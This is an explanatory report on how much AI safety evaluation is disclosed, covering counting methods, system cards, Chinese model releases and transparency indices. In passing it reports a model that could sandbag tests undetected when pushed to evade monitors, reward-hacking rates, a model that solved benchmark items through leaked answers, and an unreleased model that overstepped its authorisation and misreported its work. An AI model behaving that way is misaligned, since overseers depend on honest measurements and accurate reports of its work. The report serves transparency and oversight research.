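# How Much of AI Safety Testing Becomes Public, and How Soon

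## What AI safety evaluations are and how results become public

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves harmfully, or how well its safeguards prevent misuse. AI companies test their own models, and outside firms, non-profits and government institutes run more tests, sometimes under contract. Some of the results are published, usually in a long technical document released when a model launches. The rest stay with whoever ran the test. Nobody appears to keep a full register of completed evaluations, so outsiders cannot look up how many results are unpublished.

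The term "safety evaluation" has narrower and broader meanings. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it means a test of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, which excludes tests of specific capabilities. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's industry department (ISED), evaluations cover a model's capabilities, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and its safeguards. The broader meaning suits a report on what becomes public, because developers tend to publish all of these results in the same documents.

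### Two tests, from set-up to score

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic ran one in biology on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from Anthropic's write-up. Expert teams used the model to work on a research problem and submitted a report. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders scored the reports and estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Most participants (13 of 16 in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report has yet scored above 3 out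 of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrates the novelty of small variations on existing work.

Anthropic had to judge whether those scores put the model over CB-2, its second danger threshold for biology, and decided that they did not. thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher score would have changed it, which seems a fair complaint. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what each one measured and what claims that supports. The biology exercise measured the quality of reports by expert teams. People care about what a malicious team could actually make, and inferring that from the reports takes judgement.

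Testing safeguards is closer to ordinary software testing. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as a web page, and meant to divert the agent from what its user wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that used an automated attacker called GPT-Red and measured the share of queries on which the model resisted. With Astra, that share rose from 96.23% to 99.79% for prompt injections, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it had been.

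That is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent of one another, a defence that holds 99.79% of the time would still fail at least once in a hundred attempts about 19% of the time. In one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its training to refuse, OpenAI passes a model only if it withholds unsafe help on all *n* allowed attempts. A model can therefore look nearly perfect when each attempt is scored separately and still fail this stricter test. Small samples also make scores uncertain. In a worked example from ISED, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

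### Who runs the tests

Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes. Developers also have the best access, since they can test unfinished versions, switch off the finished product's filters, and repeat a test throughout training.

Outside evaluators under contract get some of that access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. In the first, an outside team applies its own methods to a model before launch. In the second, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys about how much it helped. In the third, assessors review OpenAI's own methods, which may produce no separate test result. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, OpenAI asked assessors to criticise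 its in-house experiments because few outsiders had the resources to repeat them. The evaluators OpenAI names include METR, which measures how long a task an AI can complete by itself; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; Irregular, which works on cybersecurity; and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

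Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both work with OpenAI. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses which systems to test, when, and for which risks, and presents its answers as a starting point for discussion. Practice has become more settled since then. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes, has written a step-by-step guide for third-party evaluators that covers everything from choosing an objective to drawing out a model's full abilities.

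Researchers with ordinary public access can only test the product as customers get it. They sign no confidentiality agreement with the developer, but there is a lot they cannot check. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's documentation for two mid-2026 models in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and reported that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that documentation. Some headline results depend on in-house testing frameworks, very large computing budgets, or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public.

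One organisation can work under several of these arrangements. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, runs private evaluations for AI developers and worked with OpenAI on prompt-injection tests for the Astra card. In December 2026 it also launched a public tracker, which it funds itself and fully controls editorially. The first results included reward-hacking rates of between 0.7% and 9.5% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reward hacking means that a model games the scoring of a task without doing the task. Gray Swan says that much of the developers' own evaluation data remains private. It has a product to promote, but it also has direct experience of private evaluations. Whether its results become public depends on the arrangement behind each test, and the same staff could run both public and private tests.

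### From test run to publication

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That finding was published, and other results show where between testing and publication it might have been left out.

A result begins as a test run, and some results go no further because the run was faulty or the developer has retired the test. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection evaluations from its cards, saying that recent models had saturated them, meaning that nearly all of them score close to the maximum. A result can also come from a version that nobody outside the developer will ever use. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 used an early version that, in the words thezvi quotes, "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model".

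The write-up of a test result then leaves out some detail. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the dangerous-capability testing of eight companies. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but did not disclose the scope or method of the tests. Google described the method of its deception tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a separate paper rather than in the model card.

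In the review that follows, lawyers and managers may want to cut details to protect trade secrets. For safety reasons, ISED also recommends withholding datasets that contain hazardous information, techniques for breaking safeguards, and test questions that could leak into the training data of later models. It suggests telling governments and developers more than the public, so the same result may exist in a full version and a shorter public one.

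The decision on whether to release a model may be the most important stage for the publication of its test results. OpenAI decided to release Astra, with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said in late September that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. Developers use safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready and normally publish the results at launch, so a bad enough result can cancel the launch at which it would have been published. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, the outputs of a model that is not yet public are also confidential, including work that outside evaluators produced with it.

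Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced what it had found about the model's cyber capabilities and promised more details of its testing in the system card. It published the card on 3 September 2026.

Developers sometimes revise results after publishing them. On 9 September, OpenAI rewrote a section of the Astra card on how the model reasons about being graded and removed a comparison plot that it found confusing. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the original run. Anthropic lowered a web-research benchmark score in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 from 86.81% to 86.57%. It had found 11 problems that the model solved in unintended ways and rerun them with the leaked answers blocked. Anyone who counts published results therefore needs to record which version of each document they read and the date they read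 it.

### Where the results appear

Most developers' results appear in a system card, a report that the developer publishes about a model or product. Some companies call this a "model card", and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses that term for itself in its introduction. Some models do not have their own card. OpenAI published its safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card.

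The Astra card opens with a change log, followed by seven headline findings. Most are improvements on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Two findings are less comforting. Astra is rated Critical for cyber capability, and it has become harder to monitor. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

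The body of the card covers unsafe requests, resistance to attack, health, factual errors, alignment, monitoring and dangerous capabilities. A typical entry describes the set-up, compares Astra with earlier models in a table or chart, and adds a sentence or two of interpretation. For example, OpenAI reports general improvement on requests that combine text and images, with one decline, on hateful content, that was not statistically significant. It warns that readers should not generally compare the scores with those in older cards, because the datasets and grading methods have changed. Separate sections cover outside work by UK AISI on alignment and on monitoring, and by Apollo Research on alignment. OpenAI's newest flagship card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November and has much the same layout.

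A system card mostly goes through one model test by test, whereas a risk report uses test results as evidence for an overall judgement of how much danger a developer's systems pose. Evaluators also publish their own reports, which can cover unreleased models. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 card came out, METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and thezvi notes that the figure referred to an internal model, not the one Anthropic was releasing. The methods tend to appear in academic papers, as in Google's case, so readers may need two documents for a full account of one test.

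### Why the published share matters

People outside the companies judge a model's risk from the results they can read, and they will misjudge it if those results are a slanted selection or arrive after the model is in wide use. For example, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes three sets of biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress over GPT-6 Astra, the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found gains on some measures and losses on others. OpenAI published all three sets of results. If it had published only its own, readers would have had no reason to suspect that the model's biological abilities had grown.

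## What counts as a completed evaluation and as a disclosed result

The disclosure rate is the number of disclosed results, D, divided by the number of completed evaluations, N:

disclosure rate = D / N

If developers completed 40 evaluations (N) in a year and published the results of 12 (D), the rate is 12/40, or 30%. An outsider can count D, though finding and reading all the documents is slow. Counting N requires the testers' own records, which are mostly private, and some government testing is secret. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, will test those companies' models in classified environments.

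Outsiders know about some tests whose results they cannot read, because somebody mentioned them. Let K be the number of completed evaluations that outsiders know of, whether or not they can see the result. Every disclosed result comes from a known evaluation, so D ≤ K ≤ N, and D/K is an upper bound on the disclosure rate, D/N. If outsiders know of 20 of the 40 evaluations above, they can correctly say that the rate is at most 12/20, or 60%. They can't say how far below 60% it is, because with the same 12 results and 20 known tests, N could be 400 and the rate 3%.

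A company can score higher on this bound by keeping tests secret. A company that never mentions an unpublished test has D equal to K and scores 100%, while a company that publishes 12 results and admits to 8 more tests scores 60%. D/K is therefore useful for setting an upper limit on an unknown rate, but it is a poor way to rank companies.

CAISI provides a real example of K. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Commerce Department said CAISI had completed more than 40 "model assessments", some of them on unreleased systems. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* gives the same number but calls them "evaluations". If someone had found ten published CAISI reports at that point (an invented figure), they could say CAISI had published less than a quarter of its assessments. The total comes from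 CAISI's parent department, so it may be CAISI's full N.

But that calculation only works if a report and an assessment cover the same amount of testing. CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, covers software engineering, cyber tasks, science and mathematics. This single assessment contains many tests, and the mathematics tests are not safety evaluations.

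### Four units of count

There are at least four ways to count evaluations. One is by test run, meaning one execution of a test on one version of a model. Another is by test suite, meaning all the runs of a set of related tests, such as cyber tests, on one model. Many published counts use larger units, either the model release or the company.

Suppose four companies release ten models in a year. They test each model with four suites, covering biology, cyber, deception and safeguards. They run each suite five times, once on each of four checkpoints (versions saved during training) and once on the final version. Three of the companies publish results, covering six models between them. For each of those models, they report two suites, and only the run on the final version.

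| Unit | Total | With a published result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Model release | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Test suite on one model | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Test run | 200 | 12 | 6% |

All four percentages are correct. The figures for companies and releases measure coverage, because a company or release counts in full as soon as one of its results is public. If the fourth company published one suite for one model, coverage would rise to 100% of companies and 70% of releases, but the share of suites published would rise only from 30% to 32.5%. If the other three companies instead published the missing suites for their six models, the share of suites would double to 60% and neither coverage figure would change. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts releases, so its figures measure coverage.

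The best unit for a disclosure rate is probably one test suite run on one model. Individual runs include crashes, rehearsals and repeats that few readers would miss, so the 6% figure overstates how secretive these companies are. But a company could run a suite five times and publish only the best score, and the suite would still count as fully disclosed. A careful count would therefore also record how many times each suite was run.

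Counting evaluations also requires deciding where one test ends and another begins. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled a database of about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models. They sort each score into a five-level hierarchy, from a family of related benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) down to a single metric. In their database, OpenAI's GPT-5 has 213 results on 118 benchmarks from 19 organisations. D for GPT-5 could be 213 or 118, depending on whether the unit is a result or a benchmark.

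Averages cause a similar problem. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, examined the public documentation of three models. For a version of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, it found one safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets, and no score for any single dataset. The developer has disclosed the result if the six datasets count as one evaluation, but has disclosed none of the six results if each dataset counts separately. An average can also hide a low score on a particular risk. Five scores of 95 and one of 8.6, for example, would average 80.6.

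### Hard cases

This report counts a result as disclosed if it is specific, tied to a named system, and publicly available. Publications often meet only some of these conditions.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry, publishes many results without the models' names. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes CAICT's July 2025 tests of 15 coding models. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Only four models did better than medium, so at least five of the nine Qwen models were rated medium or high risk, but a customer choosing between Qwen models can't tell which ones. The totals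 therefore add 15 to K and nothing to D.

CAICT also wrote that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, produced harmful content at a rate that rose 200% under attack. Nobody can act on this finding without the model's name. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT did name the model they tested, DeepSeek R1. The test found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories of content, and this result counts towards D.

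Testers can have a good reason for leaving names out. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes anonymised scores for version 0.5 of a chatbot safety benchmark. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes that version as a demo and a work in progress. Naming a company beside a score from an unfinished test could be unfair. The tests still belong in K because they took place.

Even D can be hard to count. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that CAICT's original 2024 benchmark covered topics such as "appeal for power", while a May 2025 update reported only on hallucination (false statements presented as fact). Ding took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking, but later wrote that he had been wrong because he had missed the assessments of coding models. Ding reads Chinese and has followed this benchmark since it began, so someone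 compiling figures for dozens of testers will presumably miss more.

Some developers say that they tested a model but don't report the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Z.ai, responding to the institute's survey, said CAICT had evaluated its work for "general safety issues". That adds at least one to K and nothing to D. Google's launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0 is harder to classify, because it described a review by the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee, but Dhar and colleagues found no concrete safety findings in it. The committee may have reviewed many test results, or it may only have met and read a memo. To keep K below N, anyone counting should add an evaluation only when somebody has said that a test took place.

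K does not increase when a developer reports nothing. For example, Dhar and colleagues found no safety evaluations in the documentation they examined for Qwen3-4B-Base. Alibaba may have run none, or it may have run some without publishing the results. The entry in the EvalCards template is "N.A" in either case.

A result on an earlier checkpoint counts as disclosed for that checkpoint only. METR's published work on an early version of Mythos 5.2 belongs in D as a result about that early version, and the version customers use needs its own entry. Counting by release tends to attribute the early result to the finished product, and it leaves out tests of models that never launch, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

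A redacted report still counts as a disclosed result if it gives the model's name and score, as when a biology report omits only its laboratory instructions. If the score is gone, the report is only a statement that testing took place. One company in the Future of Life Institute's survey lets its outside evaluators publish after company review or possible redaction. Unless the published version marks the cuts, readers can't know whether the company removed a sentence or a whole test.

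Results that only officials can read are not disclosed. The same rule should apply to CAISI's results, although CAISI is not a regulator and developers work with it voluntarily. These results may be some of the most informative, since The Decoder reports that developers give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safety guardrails. Testing these versions reveals more about the worst case than testing the finished product. A CAISI test enters K if CAISI or the developer mentions it, and D only if one of them publishes the result.

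When a developer edits or removes a report, D depends on the date of the count. If a company publishes a score in March and deletes it in June, a count in April includes the score but a count in July does not. A researcher could reasonably count every score that was ever public instead, which would give a different D from July onwards. Either way, without a copy saved before the deletion, the score will look like one that the company never published.

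### Estimating N from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count in full. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, they infer that the first catch was about half of the fish in the lake.

The same arithmetic works on lists. Suppose that developers' reports mention 40 evaluations, outside evaluators' reports mention 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Two-thirds of the second list (20 of 30) is also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of everything, then the first list should contain about two-thirds of all evaluations, and 40 is two-thirds of 60. In general:

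estimated N = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number on both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different evaluations, so the estimate of 60 leaves 10 that are on neither list. If 15 of the 50 had disclosed results, the upper bound D/K would be 15/50, or 30%, and the estimated rate would be 15/60, or 25%.

This method probably doesn't work for AI evaluations, because it assumes that a test's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. One company's decision can affect both lists. OpenAI, for example, approves what its assessors publish, so it may let them report the same tests that it describes in its own system card and keep other tests out of both. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, if evaluators don't write up work that a system card already describes. Nobody has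 the data to say which effect is bigger.

A worse problem is that some tests have no chance of appearing on either list. If we add 40 evaluations to the example, all under agreements that forbid anyone to mention them, N rises to 100 and the true disclosure rate falls to 15%. The lists still contain 40 and 30 evaluations with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. A third list can help statisticians correct for dependence between the first two, but it can't reveal tests missing from all three.

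Matching the lists is also harder for tests than for marked fish. Reuel and colleagues wrote software to recognise variant names, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". When they checked a sample by hand, the software had handled 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. If someone counting failed to recognise 5 of the 20 shared evaluations, the counted overlap would fall to 15 and the estimate would rise from 60 to 80.

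Their database also has little overlap between reporting parties. For 98.2% of its pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party reported a score. Even when two parties report on the same pairing, they have often run the test separately, so their scores come from two completed evaluations. For example, the scores three organisations report for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%, so they are unlikely to be copies of a single result.

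### Asking the testers

Outsiders can't work out N, so somebody has to ask the people who ran the tests. The Evaluation Cards proposal includes a long reporting checklist, which Reuel and colleagues built from 730 recommendations in 52 papers. Several of its questions concern what is missing from a report. Evaluators would state whether they also ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication. They would also explain how they deal with "file-drawer" risks, meaning the risk that finished studies go unpublished, and give a timeline from running the test to releasing the results, including who received them at each stage.

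Full and honest answers from every developer would provide most of what is needed to work out N, and the timelines would give the publication lag. There is no sign that developers routinely answer these questions. Reuel and colleagues report no count of answers, and their online platform could not produce one, because it has no field for unreported tests. They deliberately left out decisions about the testing process, arguing that evaluators won't adopt a system that makes them fill in fields with no published trace, and that such information is better recorded through preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a plan before they start. That is a sensible way to get a platform adopted, but it leaves out information needed to work out N. The platform does have a field for a link to a preregistration, but it is filled in for 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks.

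Timing is slightly better documented. The data format behind the platform has an optional field for the date of the test and a compulsory one for the date the database record was created. In one of the paper's worked examples, the software company Writer tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on science questions on 18 April 2026, and the record gives the time of the test to the second.

The older EvalCards template covers less. It has space for a model's safety scores and for outside risk assessments, with the evaluator's name and a link, but none of its main fields are about tests that the developer ran and did not report.

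A few companies have given partial answers without using either form. OpenAI, for example, explained why it dropped two prompt-injection tests. Another company told the Future of Life Institute that all its external safety tests were complete before broad internal deployment, but gave no dates.

The Evaluation Cards checklist also suggests using hashes to prove that a private preregistration existed. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later receives the document can check that it matches. If a developer published one hash for every evaluation it planned, outsiders could count the hashes without learning what any test was about, and could later ask which ones had led to a published result. A developer could still run tests without registering them, so an auditor would have to compare the hashes with the company's internal logs.

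## The share of AI releases with published safety results

Most existing counts measure the share of model releases, AI products or companies with published safety results, and they can seem to contradict each other. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 3.6% of the Chinese model releases it examined. A team of academics who looked only at companies' flagship models concluded that developers usually publish risk tests. Both findings can be true because they cover different sets of models.

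### 857 releases from nine Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis published the largest of these counts in October 2026. It covers 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. For nine (1.1%), the result was available at or before launch.

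Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news article in Arabic, describes the researchers' method. They listed 741 product models and 116 research models. For each one they recorded the date it became public, its licence and whether the developer had released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They then read model cards, launch notes and technical reports. A release counted as having published safety results if these documents contained a figure or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

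SemiAnalysis did not count general statements about safety. In a public document about how it trains its models, for example, DeepSeek writes that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests and is developing internal systems for managing risk. These statements don't show how any particular DeepSeek model performed, so SemiAnalysis was right to exclude such statements.

SemiAnalysis found results for 31 of the 857 releases and no disclosure for 813, which leaves 13 unaccounted for. These 13 probably had some safety disclosure that fell short of the rule, such as a claim that the developer had tested the model. The Indian Express describes the 813 as releases with "no safety disclosure", which fits this explanation. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, instead describes them as releases with no published test results. But if only 31 releases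 had results, that group should contain 826.

The figures on timing have a smaller gap. Antipov reports that 16 releases got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days. Adding the nine that had results by launch gives 25, which leaves six of the 31 unaccounted for. SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date those six results, but this is a guess. Even if all six were available at launch, the share would rise only from 1.1% to 1.8%, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

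Only four of the nine launch-day documents described behavioural safety, meaning how the model acts when people use it. Only three, or about 0.35% of the 857 releases, included tests of cyber or biological capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to having a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

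Antipov singles out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as the most noticeable gap because 93% of them have no published safety results. The gap matters because these models are developing faster than others. The 7% with results is still about twice the share for all releases, so Chinese developers seem to be somewhat more open about their reasoning models than about the rest.

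### What counting every model size does to the share

Developers often release a model in several sizes so that customers can choose a more capable version or a cheaper one. SemiAnalysis counted each size as a separate release and did not apply the main model's results to the others. This is reasonable because a small model can behave differently from a large one trained on similar data, and customers who use the small model need to know how it performed.

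However, counting each model size as a separate release lowers the share a lot. Suppose one developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest, while a rival releases a single model and publishes results for it. Both have published results for their best model, but the first developer's share is 12.5% and the rival's is 100%. The first developer could have reached 100% without publishing anything more, by not releasing the other seven sizes. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis warned against using its company percentages as a safety ranking, because developers name their versions and sizes differently.

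Counting families of releases instead of individual releases would be equally reasonable, and could plausibly make the headline figure several times higher. If the 857 releases came in families of five on average, there would be about 171 families, and the 31 results could cover at most 31 of them, or 18%. With families of ten, the maximum would be 36%. These family sizes are invented, and the true shares would be lower if several of the 31 results belonged to the same family.

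Including research models affects the share much less. If SemiAnalysis had excluded all 116 of them, and all 31 results were for products, the share would have risen only to 4.2%.

The count also gives every release the same weight, so an experimental model that a few hundred people download counts as much as the model behind a popular chatbot. If developers tend to publish results for their most popular models, models with published results would account for well over 3.6% of use. Measuring this would require usage data, and developers publish little of it.

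### What the Chinese count leaves open

SemiAnalysis points out that developers may have privately tested many of the 813 releases that have no disclosure, so its 3.6% figure is not a disclosure rate.

SemiAnalysis could also have missed outside testing, because the documents it read come mainly from developers. CAICT's tests would add few releases to the 31, since most of the results are anonymised, as ChinAI notes. But a customer deciding whether to use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could read CAISI's assessment of it even if Z.ai had published none of its own results.

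The newest releases in the sample had also had only days to acquire a late result, while the oldest had had years.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some major launches, but those are flagship models, while the 3.6% covers Chinese models of every size. A fair comparison would require listing every model these companies have released since 2021, including the small and specialised ones, and looking for safety results for each. OpenAI's share would include some of its smaller models, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the overall figure is unknown.

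I would expect the American share to be higher, but the size of the difference is anyone's guess.

### Flagship models in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that they and others build products on. Each company gets a score out of 100, based on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025.

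Most of the indicators have nothing to do with safety tests. The 2025 edition has 34 on the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what happens afterwards. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, define five indicators on risks and five on mitigations, which are measures to reduce those risks. The ones that bear most directly on safety testing are these:

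| Indicator | What the company must disclose | Requires a test result? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks taxonomy | The risks it considered when developing the model | No |
| Risks evaluation | Its evaluation of those risks before release, published at the time of release | Yes |
| External reproducibility of risks evaluation | Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the evaluation | No |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Which outside groups evaluated the model before deployment | No |
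| External risk evaluation | Which parties it contracted to evaluate risks | No |
| Mitigations efficacy | The measured effect of safeguards added after the main stage of training | Yes |
| External reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the test of those safeguards | No |

Only two of these seven cover the results of safety tests. A company that went from publishing no results to publishing all of them would gain two points out of 100, or four if it also released the code and prompts. It could get both points for outside evaluation by naming the evaluators, even if their findings stayed secret.

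A company's total score on the index does not reliably show how open it is about safety testing. IBM ranked first in 2025 with 95, the highest score in the index's history. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Some of them publish long system cards with many dangerous-capability tests, but those cards earn few points in an index that also covers water use and data workers' pay.

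Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose capability and risk evaluations for their flagship models. This looks very different from the 3.6%, but the index covers only one model from each company, usually the best documented, while SemiAnalysis looked at everything the developers released. Alibaba and DeepSeek are in both samples. A developer could get the index's point for risk evaluation without publishing anything about dozens of its other models.

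The published results also have limited value to outsiders. Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before deployment. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers.

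### How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is real

The 2024 increase and the 2025 decrease both look dramatic, but researchers changed their method each time.

In 2023, the team gathered public information on ten companies, scored it, and gave the companies a chance to object. In 2024, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and 14 did so. In these reports, companies disclosed information they had never made public before on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. The new information was mainly about the human labour used to create training data, computing power, and policies on how customers may use the model. None of these concerns safety results, so the 2024 rise is weak evidence that companies had become more open about their tests.

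In 2025, the researchers changed the indicators, adding more questions about data acquisition, usage and monitoring after release. Ten of the twelve indicators on usage data and impact were new, and these are among the subjects companies disclose least about. The researchers also merged the sections on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, and replaced two indicators about describing risks with a more demanding one. A company that published the same safety information in both years could therefore have earned fewer points in 2025.

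The set of companies also changed. The 2025 edition contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Without them, the average would be about 45.5 instead of 40.7. The 13 did not include Hugging Face and Stability AI, which had both scored well above average in 2023, or Aleph Alpha, which had earned about half of its 2024 points from newly published information.

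The information also came from different sources. Six of the 13 companies (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) did not prepare their own reports in 2025, so the researchers collected the information themselves, with some help from AI agents. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they really are more open, since the reports are themselves a form of disclosure. A company that filed a report in 2024 but not in 2025 gave the public less information, though the documents it publishes with its models may be just as open as before.

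Looking at individual companies removes the effect of newcomers. Wan and colleagues list these declines between 2024 and 2025:

| Company | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

These losses average 15.5 points, a little less than the overall fall of about 17. The average overstates the change for a typical returning company because the list includes only companies whose scores fell. New indicators affected all six companies, but Amazon lost only two points, so the indicators alone are unlikely to explain Meta's loss of 29. Mistral probably lost points partly because it didn't prepare a report, although Anthropic didn't prepare one either and lost only five.

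Some of the declines are real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though these figures concern computing rather than safety.

Companies probably became less transparent overall in 2025, but changes in method make it hard to tell by how much. The average score doesn't show whether they became less open about safety tests in particular. Scores on the risk-evaluation indicator would be better evidence if they were first adjusted for the change in its wording.

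Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had middling scores. They are among the largest developers, and all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If this is right, an index will improve disclosure most at the least transparent companies, and a company may stop improving its disclosures once it looks respectable.

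### Agents, social impacts and company practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It rated 13 of them at frontier levels of autonomy, meaning that they could do the most without a person stepping in. Four of those 13 (31%) disclosed safety evaluations.

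That share is much higher than 3.6%, but it covers only a short list of prominent products. With only 13 agents, one more disclosure would raise it by almost eight percentage points. The share also depends on whether one counts agents or the models they run on. Many agents run on a model for which the developer has published a system card, but the added tools create new risks. For example, an agent that follows a malicious instruction might delete somebody's files. Safety results for the model therefore can't fully show how safe the agent is, and the agent may come from a different company that has run no safety tests.

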